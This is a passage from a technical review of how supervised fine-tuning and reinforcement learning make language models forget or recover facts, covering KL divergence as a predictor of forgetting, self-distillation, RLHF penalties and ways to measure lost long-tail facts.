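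In the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, training on random identifiers did very little harm, even though those questions had the same wording as the questions about real cities. This suggests that a loss of attention to names is not the whole explanation. But a model can learn a million random identifiers only by attending closely to each one, so that training may have kept its attention on the subject. Both mechanisms could operate in ordinary fine-tuning, in proportions that depend on the data.

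Training seems to suppress some facts instead of erasing them. When Dang and colleagues added a small number of familiar facts at the end of training, accuracy recovered even on attributes that those facts didn't cover. A model that has suppressed the right year still gives users the wrong one, but a developer may be able to recover the right answer with little further training.

### Less well-known facts

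If small margins make facts fragile, a model should more often lose the facts it knew less reliably. Kaplan and colleagues tested held-out facts from the other categories. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell 21 points, from 64% to 43%, while accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell about 13 points from its level before fine-tuning. In the two larger models, accuracy fell 18 to 19 points on MaybeKnown facts and 11 to 12 points on HighlyKnown facts.

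Only part of that difference comes from the new facts. Training only on known facts also lowered MaybeKnown accuracy, to about 60%. Compared with that control, new facts lowered accuracy by about 17 points on MaybeKnown questions and about 15 on HighlyKnown questions. Those losses were 28% and 16% of the answers that the control model got right, so the model still lost a larger share of the facts it knew less reliably.

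WeaklyKnown facts do not follow this pattern. The base model got 15% to 17% of them right, and after training with new facts it still got about 14%. Training only on known facts reduced accuracy to 4% or 5%. The researchers suggest that practice on easy facts may make the model worse at retrieving difficult ones. The memory model is of little use here, because the right answer was never the base model's first choice in the original test and so had no positive margin to lose.

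Earlier results from Gekhman and colleagues are also mixed. With a natural mix of categories in the training set, accuracy fell by 2.5 points on HighlyKnown facts and 5.9 points on MaybeKnown facts between early stopping and 50 passes. But with only Unknown facts in the training set, HighlyKnown accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, while MaybeKnown accuracy fell from 52.9% to 36.6%. The model may already have lost its most fragile MaybeKnown answers by early stopping, because a model trained on MaybeKnown examples got about 70% of MaybeKnown facts right. Even so, the drop in HighlyKnown accuracy shows that severe training can damage a model's most secure facts.

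### Differences by mastery

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, used a finer scale for how well a model knows a fact. They had each of five Llama models complete every fact in 21 phrasings, ten times per phrasing, and grouped the facts by the share of correct completions, which they call mastery. They then fine-tuned the models on facts from one group at a time. The training facts came from ten topics about locations, and the test facts came from those ten and 14 others.

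The table shows how much the choice of training group affected accuracy. Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of the five training sets, each with 1,920 examples.

| Completions right before fine-tuning | Llama-3-8B, same topics | Llama-3-8B, other topics | Llama-3-70B, same topics | Llama-3-70B, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 24 | 9 | 21 | 9 |
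| 25% to 50% | 21 | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| 50% to 75% | 15 | 10 | 23 | 7 |
| Over 75% | 10 | 8 | 18 | 7 |

Accuracy on poorly mastered facts generally depended more on the training data, though the difference was large only for the smaller model on familiar topics. The table omits facts that the base models never completed correctly, because accuracy on these always stayed below 4%.

These figures compare fine-tuned models with one another, so they don't show how much accuracy any of them lost relative to the pretrained model. Part of the gap reflects how well the training set matched the test. On same-topic facts in the lowest mastery group (up to 25%), the smaller model did best after training on facts from that group. On facts about other topics with a mastery of 50% or less, the larger model did worst after training on the best-mastered facts. Unfamiliar training data therefore isn't the only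 cause of low accuracy.

Ye and colleagues also measured KL at the first token of the answer. Averaging over a whole reply would dilute the divergence at that token. They took the fine-tuned model's ten most likely tokens, rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten to sum to one, and calculated the reverse KL. For Llama-3-8B, the divergence was high after 60 training examples, lower after 240, and higher again with more data. This later rise was steepest after training on poorly mastered facts, and accuracy fell as the divergence grew.

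This is some of the most direct evidence that KL at the factual token tracks the loss of facts. But it covers only facts with mastery above 75%, so it doesn't show how much divergence accompanies the loss of a fragile fact. Rescaling over ten tokens also hides part of the change if the right answer has dropped out of the fine-tuned model's top ten.

The loss was partly reversible here too. After the model was trained on 1,920 facts that it had never completed correctly, restoring the pretrained values of the 20% of weights that had changed most raised accuracy on the same topics from 45.0% to 54.8%.

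### From small margins to long-tail facts

A small margin, low mastery and low frequency in the pretraining data are separate properties of a fact. Kaplan and colleagues predict that facts with small margins are easier to forget, but they categorize facts by how consistently the model answers under different prompts. Consistency is a reasonable stand-in for margin, since a small margin can easily change sign when the prompt changes. Mastery is a similar stand-in, but neither measures how often a fact appears in the pretraining data.

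The evidence for a link with frequency comes mainly from Ghosal and colleagues. They analysed a single-layer transformer and defined a fact's "salience" as how strongly the subject alone favours the right answer. They proved that, under certain conditions, salience is at least proportional to the number of times the fact appears in pretraining. The more salient a fact is, the more attention to the subject the model can lose and still answer correctly. In simulations where some subjects were far more common than others, fine-tuning on common subjects gave better accuracy than fine-tuning on rare ones. This gap shrank with longer pretraining and nearly closed when the frequencies were more even.

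For real language models, they estimated frequency from Wikipedia data. The choice between popular and obscure training questions barely affected accuracy on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the effect grew as they included less popular ones. This is empirical evidence that less popular facts are more sensitive to fine-tuning data. However, like Ye and colleagues, they compared fine-tuned models with one another and didn't follow individual facts from before training to after.

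The claim that fine-tuning tends to erase long-tail facts because their margins are small is therefore a plausible inference from the combined results of several experiments. It won't hold for every fact, since a model can memorise a rare fact with a large margin and know a common one with a small margin.

### Reinforcement learning

These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues think their findings may extend to preference methods such as DPO but leave the question to future work. The results don't establish that reinforcement learning, where developers most often use a KL penalty, causes the same interference.

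The memory model gives some reason to expect a weaker effect. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model samples an answer $a$ for subject $j$, and training multiplies the update by $A$, the amount by which the reward exceeds a baseline:

$$\Delta W = \eta A\,(u_a - \bar{u}_j)\,k_j^\top$$

In reinforcement learning, the overlap between subjects has the same effect as before, so an update can still change facts that no prompt covers. But if every answer gets the same reward, the average update is zero, because the average of $u_a$ over the model's own samples is $\bar{u}_j$. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model samples, whereas SFT always pushes towards the answer in the training data, even if the model would almost never give it.

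A reward that favours some answers over others removes this protection. For example, if a reward model gives higher rewards to replies that state a date confidently, training could raise the scores of the dates sampled for one club and also shift the scores of dates for similar clubs. Experiments that track held-out facts through reinforcement learning could test whether this happens often enough to matter.

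## Whether limiting KL preserves factual knowledge

Fine-tuning can make a model forget facts that the training data never mentions, but limiting KL might prevent most of this forgetting. There is good evidence that models that stay closer to their reference model forget less. In one set of experiments, adding a KL term to supervised fine-tuning preserved most of the facts that the model forgot without it. The evidence is weaker for the reverse KL penalty used in RLHF. Nearly all the tests use broad benchmarks or facts the model already knew fairly well.

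### KL as a predictor of forgetting

The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes from *RL's Razor* comes from a small image classifier. The researchers needed hundreds of complete training runs, which would have cost too much with language models, so they instead trained a three-layer network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. Then they fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. The network could answer "even" by naming any even digit, so many different sets of probabilities were equally correct.

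They collected about 500 networks for each training method, including copies saved partway through training. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve relating it to the loss of accuracy.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
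| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

SFT and reinforcement learning followed the same curve, and so did two versions of SFT with different labels. The direction of KL made little difference here.

The researchers also tested whether lowering the KL would itself reduce forgetting. They computed the labels that would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the least KL from the starting network, then used those labels for SFT. The resulting networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the labels were the only change to SFT.

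The relationship was looser in language models, with an R² of 0.71. The researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or using software tools, and measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including tests of common sense, coding and academic knowledge. They attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. Models trained with GRPO kept nearly the same benchmark scores, while SFT models generally lost accuracy on the benchmarks as they improved on the new task.

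None of these GRPO runs had a KL penalty, so although they are evidence that models with low KL forget less, they don't test whether limiting KL would help. The researchers explain the low KL by arguing that reinforcement learning only reweights responses the model already writes. They prove that, under idealised conditions, it converges to the model with the lowest reverse KL from the starting model among those that always succeed at the task. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, and the KL in the proof covers only the training task.

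Broad benchmarks are a poor test of such a change. If 1% of the questions in a 10,000-question benchmark depend on long-tail facts and the model loses half of those facts, its score falls by half a percentage point. The curve in *RL's Razor* could therefore predict the score exactly without revealing that the model had lost those facts.

In one comparison on unrelated text, the researchers measured how well each fine-tuned model's internal vectors preserved the similarities between random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change, a model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. This suggests that reinforcement learning disturbed much less of what the model had stored. But the measure compares whole paragraphs, so a model could keep those similarities while getting a date wrong.

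### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer academic questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. They compared SFT on answers from a much larger model, self-SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written itself, and GRPO.

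The researchers estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. Each table cell shows the KL, then the loss on other tasks in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| New task and model | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Llama 1B | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Academic questions, Llama 1B | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
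| Academic questions, Qwen 1.5B | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, Llama 1B | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, Qwen 1.5B | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit on KL explains only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six rows.

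Combining the tasks makes the relationship look weaker than it is within each task, because the arithmetic puzzles produced far larger KL values than the academic questions for similar losses. Calculated separately from the same figures, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two tasks. These correlations are rough, since each covers only six models and depends heavily on the gap between GRPO and SFT, but they reduce the apparent conflict with *RL's Razor*. In both sets of experiments, KL distinguished the methods that forget little from those that forget a lot. It was much less reliable for choosing between two SFT models.

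The differences between tasks make it hard to set a KL budget. A limit of 50 on this measure would have allowed the Llama model that lost 34.6 points after self-SFT on academic questions, but ruled out the one that learned arithmetic puzzles through GRPO and lost nothing on average.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues also tested the reverse KL penalty by running GRPO with β at 0.05 and at zero. The balance between gains on the new task and losses on others was similar in both cases, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. They conclude that reinforcement learning causes so little forgetting mainly because it trains on the model's own responses, not because of the penalty. They found that SFT also caused much less forgetting when the current model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass.

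The penalty could not help much in this experiment because there was little forgetting to prevent. With the penalty on, the larger models (7 and 8 billion parameters) lost at most 0.2 points on other tasks, except for the instruction-trained Llama model, which lost 3.4. A penalty might matter more in runs that drift further from the original model. The direction of the KL divergence is also less certain than the formula suggests. If the training program used GRPO's usual estimator in the loss, the penalty would have had the gradient of forward KL at the prefixes the model visited.

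Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain the advantage of reinforcement learning. They represent SFT as minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimising reverse KL. Both divergences compare the model with an ideal model that has learned the new task, not with the reference model. The ideal model is drawn as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task.

When the simulated model had one curve, it had to move or stretch that curve to learn the new task. The curve's overlap with the old knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL. With two curves, forward KL still reduced the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first largely intact. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further away. The simulation shows how a model can learn something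 new without disturbing most of what it knew. But a single founding year would be a tiny part of the first curve, so losing it would hardly change the overlap.

In much earlier work on InstructGPT, OpenAI found larger losses from RLHF, which lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks. The researchers raised the KL penalty coefficient, β, as high as 2, a hundred times its usual value, but scores on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2, still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Mixing pretraining data into RLHF worked better. It reversed the losses on both tests and reduced the reward only slightly.

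*RL's Razor* cites the same work as an example of KL regularisation reducing forgetting. The two accounts are compatible if the penalty prevented some of the loss but not all of it. DROP and SQuADv2 provide the passage that each question is about, so they measure reading more than recall. The advantage of pretraining data may come from the many kinds of text it contains that RLHF prompts don't call for.

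### Self-distillation

The best evidence that a KL term can preserve facts comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who added one to their experiments on new and old facts. In their version of self-distillation, a frozen snapshot of the model serves as its teacher. They first trained the model for one pass on the known facts alone, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then added the new facts and continued training, using the loss

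$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_j^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_j^{(\tau)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual SFT loss, $q_j$ and $p_j$ are the predictions of the snapshot and the current model at token $j$ of a training example, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The snapshot comes first, so this is forward KL. The temperature $\tau$ divides the models' scores before they become probabilities. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\tau$ to 0.5. This value of $\tau$ has the same effect as squaring every probability and rescaling the results to sum to one.

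They compared this with several methods that limit changes to the weights, choosing the best setting they had tried for each.

| Method | Held-out facts right | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay (pulls weights towards zero) | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from the snapshot's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (protects weights important to known facts) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
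| Low-rank adaptation (trains small added matrices) | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Held-out accuracy had peaked at about 93%. Self-distillation reduced the drop from that peak from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Stronger elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. Self-distillation also worked in the two larger models, where held-out accuracy ended at about 95%, roughly 10 points higher than after ordinary SFT.

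Varying the strength of the KL term, $\lambda$, gave further evidence that the term was responsible. Increasing $\lambda$ made the model forget fewer old facts but take much longer to learn new ones, and decreasing it had the opposite effects.

Kaplan and colleagues use their memory model to explain why a KL term works better than a weight penalty. In the model, interference does damage by changing the scores of competing answers. A KL term penalises changes in those scores, whereas a penalty on the size of a weight change applies whether or not the change affects an answer. This explanation also fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that weight changes predict forgetting poorly.

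Self-distillation also helped preserve facts in the Alpaca experiment, which used ordinary instruction data. The highest held-out factual accuracy in any run occurred during ordinary SFT, but that run ended 7.4 points below this peak. The self-distillation run ended at its own highest accuracy, 1.7 points below the SFT peak and 3.1 points above its starting point. Both methods scored similarly on a test of response quality, so the KL term didn't preserve facts simply by stopping the model from learning to follow instructions.

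The size of this benefit is uncertain because the 5.7-point gap is only 13 of the 229 test questions and the researchers ran each method once. They compared weight penalties with self-distillation only in the controlled experiments, so the Alpaca results don't show whether a weight penalty would have done as well on instruction data.

### Differences from the RLHF penalty

The text in the controlled experiments was unusually favourable to a KL term. The training examples were short questions and answers about the same four kinds of fact as the held-out questions, so factual tokens made up a large share of the average. Because the examples already contained facts such as which country a town is in, the KL term applied directly to those predictions, whether or not the model would have generated the facts itself.

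RLHF often lacks both advantages, since its replies can be long and can leave facts out. The Alpaca results suggest that a KL term can help on more varied text. But the researchers took their test questions from facts in the Alpaca dataset, so they didn't test subjects the dataset never mentioned.

The results also depended on when Kaplan and colleagues froze the teacher, which served as the reference model. Freezing it before any fine-tuning made the model learn new facts much more slowly and gave the lowest held-out accuracy of all the snapshots they tried. Freezing it after one pass worked best, and later snapshots became steadily worse. The researchers suspect that the teacher that hadn't been fine-tuned interfered with learning the question format. If so, the low accuracy wasn't caused by a loss of facts. RLHF may avoid this, because it usually starts from an SFT model that has already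 learned the format. A developer who uses the pretrained model as the reference for SFT is more likely to run into the problem.

### Facts the model knew less well

The KL term helped most with facts that the model had answered inconsistently before fine-tuning. The table gives approximate final accuracy for the smaller model, including a comparison with no new facts in training.

| Knowledge before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Self-distillation | No new facts in training |
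|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| MaybeKnown | 43% | 58% | 60% |
| WeaklyKnown | 14% | 13% | 4% to 5% |

On MaybeKnown facts, self-distillation came within about 2 points of the accuracy the model reached with no new facts to learn. The larger models benefited similarly, ending at 62% to 65% instead of 45% to 49%. This is encouraging for long-tail facts, to the extent that their main weakness is a small margin.

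Self-distillation made almost no difference to WeaklyKnown facts, where the right answer had never been the model's first choice. Ordinary SFT had caused only a small loss on these facts, so the result isn't strong evidence that self-distillation fails on them.

Limiting KL probably protects unlikely answers only weakly. In experiments with invented place names, Kaplan and colleagues applied the KL term only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, which held 91% to 92% of the probability. The model lost about 3 points on held-out facts, the same as when the term covered the full vocabulary. With 76 random tokens, it lost about 10 points, the same as with ordinary SFT. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from preserving the probabilities of likely tokens, and a correct answer outside the top 76 would get no direct protection from the restricted KL term.

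The temperature further reduces the weight of unlikely answers. If the teacher gives a wrong year a probability of 0.80 and the right year 0.02, the ratio is 40 to 1, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 1,600 to 1. If the right year then loses most of its remaining probability, the KL term hardly changes.

These categories don't measure how rare a fact is, and none of the studies of forgetting reports separate results for long-tail facts.

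| Study | Direction of KL | Text | Test of what the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor*, prediction | Forward | Inputs from the new task | Six broad benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues, prediction | Forward | 100 examples of the new task | Broad benchmarks and safety tests |
| Chen and colleagues, penalty | Reverse | Responses to training prompts | Broad benchmarks and safety tests |
| Kaplan and colleagues, KL term | Forward | Training examples | Short factual questions, grouped by reliability |
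| InstructGPT, penalty | Reverse | Responses to training prompts | Reading tests that supply the passage |

The most favourable results come from forward KL, but the RLHF penalty is reverse KL. The difference may not matter much for a fact the model knows well, but reverse KL penalizes losing an unlikely answer much less than forward KL does. Success with forward KL on well-known facts is therefore weakest as evidence that reverse KL preserves answers that were already unlikely.

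These experiments also don't compare common and long-tail facts in models with the same measured KL. That comparison would help show whether a KL budget that preserves common facts still lets a model lose long-tail ones. Without it, a good overall score doesn't show whether the model kept its long-tail facts.

### Reinforcement learning that improves recall

A large change at a factual token can also correct an error. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on short factual questions, rewarding correct answers and allowing no written reasoning. They removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so models couldn't improve their test scores by memorising the training answers.

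The table shows greedy accuracy on three of the four question sets. Natural Questions contains general factual questions, PopQA includes many about little-known subjects, and SimpleQA is deliberately difficult.

| Model and question set | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Natural Questions | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 7B, Natural Questions | 22.8% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
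| Qwen 7B, Natural Questions | 21.4% | 23.7% | 34.1% |
| Llama 8B, PopQA | 23.5% | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| OLMo 7B, PopQA | 21.1% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 7B, PopQA | 17.0% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama 8B, SimpleQA | 5.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| OLMo 7B, SimpleQA | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 7B, SimpleQA | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

Reinforcement learning added 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions, far more than SFT. It added 5 to 8 points on PopQA, so training can improve recall on a set with many long-tail facts. SFT achieved roughly three quarters or more of the PopQA gain, so some of that gain may come from practice with the question format. The researchers attribute the lack of progress on SimpleQA to the models rarely producing a correct answer that training could reward.

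To find out where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues asked each original model every question 128 times. They looked at the questions the model had got wrong with greedy decoding. When 9 to 16 of the 128 sampled answers were right, reinforcement learning corrected about 52% of the greedy answers. When none were right, it still corrected 6% to 13%.

With one or two sampled answers per question, the trained models also did as well as the original models had with 16 to 32. With 256 sampled answers, the difference between the trained and original models was much smaller. This is good evidence that training mostly moved knowledge the models already had from low probability to high.

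The most useful training questions were those the model had seemed not to know. Questions it had never answered correctly in 128 attempts made up about 18% of the data, and training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. An equal amount of data from questions it had answered correctly more than half the time produced 31%. During training, the model could still occasionally give a right answer to a question it had missed in all 128 attempts, and the reward then made that answer more likely.

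These improvements extended to other question sets, except in combinations involving SimpleQA. Training on some facts can therefore improve recall of others, though learning new facts can also interfere with old ones.

### Whether a KL budget would block the gains

A reverse KL budget doesn't distinguish a recovered fact from a lost one. Suppose the correct answer is a single token, and training raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.60 while the other tokens keep their proportions. The reverse KL is 0.60 × log(0.60/0.01) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.99), or 2.09 nats. That is slightly more than the 1.99 nats for the founding year whose probability fell from 0.90 to 0.05. Forward KL separates the two cases better, with 0.86 nats for the recovery and 2.38 for the loss.

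Yang and colleagues set the penalty coefficient at only 0.001, and they don't report how other values affected recall. Whether a stricter budget would block the improvement is therefore an inference from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has odds of 1 to 99, so it can reach a probability of one half if

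$$\beta \le \frac{1}{\log 99} \approx 0.22$$

A coefficient of 0.02 is well below that limit and should allow the improvement. At a coefficient of 2, the probability would rise only from 1% to about 1.6%.

Ordinary RLHF gives less reason for confidence, because the reward model may score a right date barely higher than a wrong one. If the difference is only 0.01, a β of 0.02 also limits the right date's probability to about 1.6%. The penalty's effect depends on the reward difference as much as on β.

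A hard cap on KL can be restrictive even when the reward is clear. If a developer allows an average of 0.1 nats per token in each reply, a five-token answer can use 0.5 nats in total. Even if all of it goes to the factual token, a right answer that starts at 1% probability can rise to only about 22%. A cap on the average over many prompts leaves more room, because training can change some answers more than others.

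A model can also lose facts while its score rises. Llama's gain on Natural Questions is about 536 of the 3,300 test questions. The gain would be the same if training had corrected 536 answers and broken none, or corrected 636 and broken 100. Yang and colleagues analyzed which answers changed only for questions that the original model got wrong, so their analysis doesn't show how many right answers the model lost.

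## Measurements and penalties aimed at rare facts

Average KL divergence can stay low, and a benchmark score can rise, while a model loses particular facts. To find these losses, developers can examine the largest divergences, measure divergence only at factual tokens, or ask the model about the facts before and after training. They can also apply a penalty at the same tokens, though researchers have tested most of these penalties on mathematics problems and not on long-tail facts.

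### Percentiles and the maximum

Developers who compress models already report more than the mean KL divergence. Quantisation compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but slightly changes the model's predictions. llama.cpp, an open-source program for running quantised models, can compare a compressed model with the original on a fixed text. Its documentation, *Perplexity*, gives the mean, maximum and percentiles of the KL divergence. It also gives percentiles of the change in the probability of the "correct" token, the one that comes next in the text.

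The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The last three columns are changes in the correct token's probability, in percentage points.

| Bits per weight (approximate) | Mean KL (nats) | Same top token | 1st percentile | 0.1th percentile | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 97.7% | −3.7 | −6.6 | −24.3 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 96.0% | −6.8 | −16.6 | −68.5 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 91.9% | −19.6 | −56.1 | −98.7 |
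| 2 | 0.445 | 71.1% | −87.2 | −98.9 | −100.0 |

The 4-bit model's mean KL of 0.031 nats would be near the low end of the range for fine-tuned models. Yet one token in 1,000 lost at least 56 percentage points of probability, while the average loss was 0.6 points. This is direct evidence that a low mean can hide large changes, although the model was quantised, not fine-tuned, and not all of these tokens are factual. One token in 1,000 also gained at least 27 points. According to the documentation, symmetrical gains and losses indicate noise, while losses larger than the gains indicate real damage.

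The comparison needs a text and both models' predictions for it. Storing the original Llama 3 model's scores for the usual test text takes 37 GiB. A program described in the blog post *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) compares six compressed models in five to ten minutes. The program scores half of a 65,536-token text, so only about 33 tokens lie above the 99.9th percentile. A faster test with about 50 short prompts gives noisy results.

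A percentile can reveal a change only if enough tokens change. If every 500-token reply contains one wrong date token, those tokens are 0.2% of the total, so they could raise the 99.9th percentile but not the 99th. If only one prompt in 1,000 asks for the date, the wrong date is one token in 500,000, and neither percentile would show it.

The maximum KL divergence would account for that date if the sample contained it, but it is noisy because it depends on a single token. In a llama.cpp comparison of two 16-bit versions of the same model, the maximum was 0.012 nats, about 485 times the mean, even though the models were almost identical.

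The largest divergence may also mark a harmless change of style. If the reference model opens a reply with "The" 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 5% of the time, the reverse KL is at least 1.99 nats, as it is for the lost founding year. Developers therefore need to read the high-divergence positions. In 100,000 tokens, the top 0.1% is only 100 positions, which one person can check. But if stylistic changes cause larger divergences at 2% of positions, the wrong date will rank below those 2,000 positions.

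Extreme percentiles can also be a poor guide to overall factual accuracy. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model 120 invented facts and tested it on new phrasings of the questions. They measured cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the right answer's tokens. Between the fifth and twelfth passes over the data, mean cross-entropy rose 60%, but the share of wrong greedy answers rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. Across all twelve passes, that share had a correlation of 0.84 with the median cross-entropy, 0.76 with the 95th percentile, 0.27 with the mean and −0.09 with the 99th percentile.

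One likely reason is that cross-entropy keeps rising as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The median avoids this problem, but it hardly moves when a model loses a few facts. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting several percentiles alongside the mean. Their results concern newly taught facts and cross-entropy, so they don't show which percentile of KL best tracks the loss of old facts.

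### KL at factual tokens

A developer can avoid most stylistic changes by averaging only over a set $F$ of factual positions:

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

In the football club reply, this raises the average from 0.004 to 1.99 nats. Ye and colleagues used a similar measure, limited to ten tokens to keep out filler words.

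Labelling the factual positions takes the most work. Software can find names and dates automatically, but it has to skip dates that the model can copy from earlier in the text. Storage is manageable, since 10,000 factual positions take about 3 GB with Qwen3's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and two bytes per probability.

This measure still averages over facts. If one date in 1,000 changes, the result is 0.002 nats. The measure also can't distinguish a lost fact from a corrected error, so developers need the correct answers to tell them apart.

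### Testing facts one by one

A more direct test is to run both models on a fixed set of questions and record, for each question, the log-probability of the right answer, its margin over the most likely wrong answer, and the greedy answer. If the probability of the right date falls from 0.90 to 0.50, its log-probability drops by 0.59 nats, even if the greedy answer is still right.

The computation takes little compute, but writing questions and checking answers takes work. A change in wording can also look like a loss of knowledge. If the fine-tuned model now starts its answer with "The club was founded in", the date becomes an unlikely first token. Adding those words to the prompt makes both models predict the date at the same point. The developer should also let the model answer freely, to check whether it still gives the date without those words in the prompt.

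To see whether rare facts suffer more, the developer can group questions by how often the pretraining data states each fact. *LMEnt* (2025) does this by counting passages that mention both the subject and the answer. It identifies the people and things in each passage, which gives better counts than searching for exact strings. It also compared a 1-billion-parameter model's answers every 20,000 pretraining steps, counting learned and forgotten facts separately. The model forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in an interval and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. The developer should therefore count gains and losses separately in every group.

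Other experiments suggest that frequency matters, but they don't test a KL limit:

- *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) edited a model's weights directly and found that more common relations, such as a country's largest city, were less affected. The ordering was approximate and applied to types of fact, not individual facts.
- *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining on new documents and found that frequency was the strongest predictor of whether models acquired or retained updated knowledge. Models briefly learned facts about common subjects and then lost them, but barely learned facts about rare ones. In one long run, factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, even though the average loss on the text never rose.

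### How many questions to ask

If fine-tuning changed 1% of facts, the probability that $n$ random questions include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

If 1% of the facts on a list changed, a random sample of 299 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% changed, the same chance requires 2,995 questions. If none of the 299 answers changed, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the facts on the list did. On a list of a million facts, nearly 10,000 could still have changed.

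A single changed answer may mean very little. The two 16-bit versions of Llama 3 had different top tokens at 0.26% of positions. At that rate, about 0.8 answers in 300 would change from rounding alone. The developer can estimate this background rate by running the same questions on two versions of the reference model that should be equivalent.

Measuring accuracy requires more questions. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 questions at 50% accuracy. For the difference between two models tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, it is 2.2 points.

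Testing both models on the same questions usually gives a more precise estimate of the change in accuracy. If training turns 60 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right in a group of 1,000 questions, accuracy falls by 2 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. The 60 losses are also worth reporting separately, because if initial accuracy was 50%, they are 12% of the answers that were right before training.

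Comparing frequency groups is harder. A developer who wants an 80% chance of distinguishing a loss rate of 8% from one of 4%, at the usual 5% significance level, needs each group to contain about 550 facts that the model knew before training. Finding that many among long-tail facts may take thousands of candidate questions.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match biological terms with their identifier codes. They trained it on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a database of gene functions, and withheld another 400. Before training, the model knew 43 of the 800 codes. It was more likely to forget the codes it had known for withheld terms than those for terms in the training data. At the same rate, researchers would need to test about 10,200 candidate facts to find 550 that the model already knew.

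Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found no significant effect of a term's popularity on whether the model lost its code, but their sample was too small to rule one out. If the 43 terms were split evenly into popular and obscure groups, the loss rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. They also counted a code as lost if the model got it wrong after any of the 20 passes, so their count includes temporary errors.

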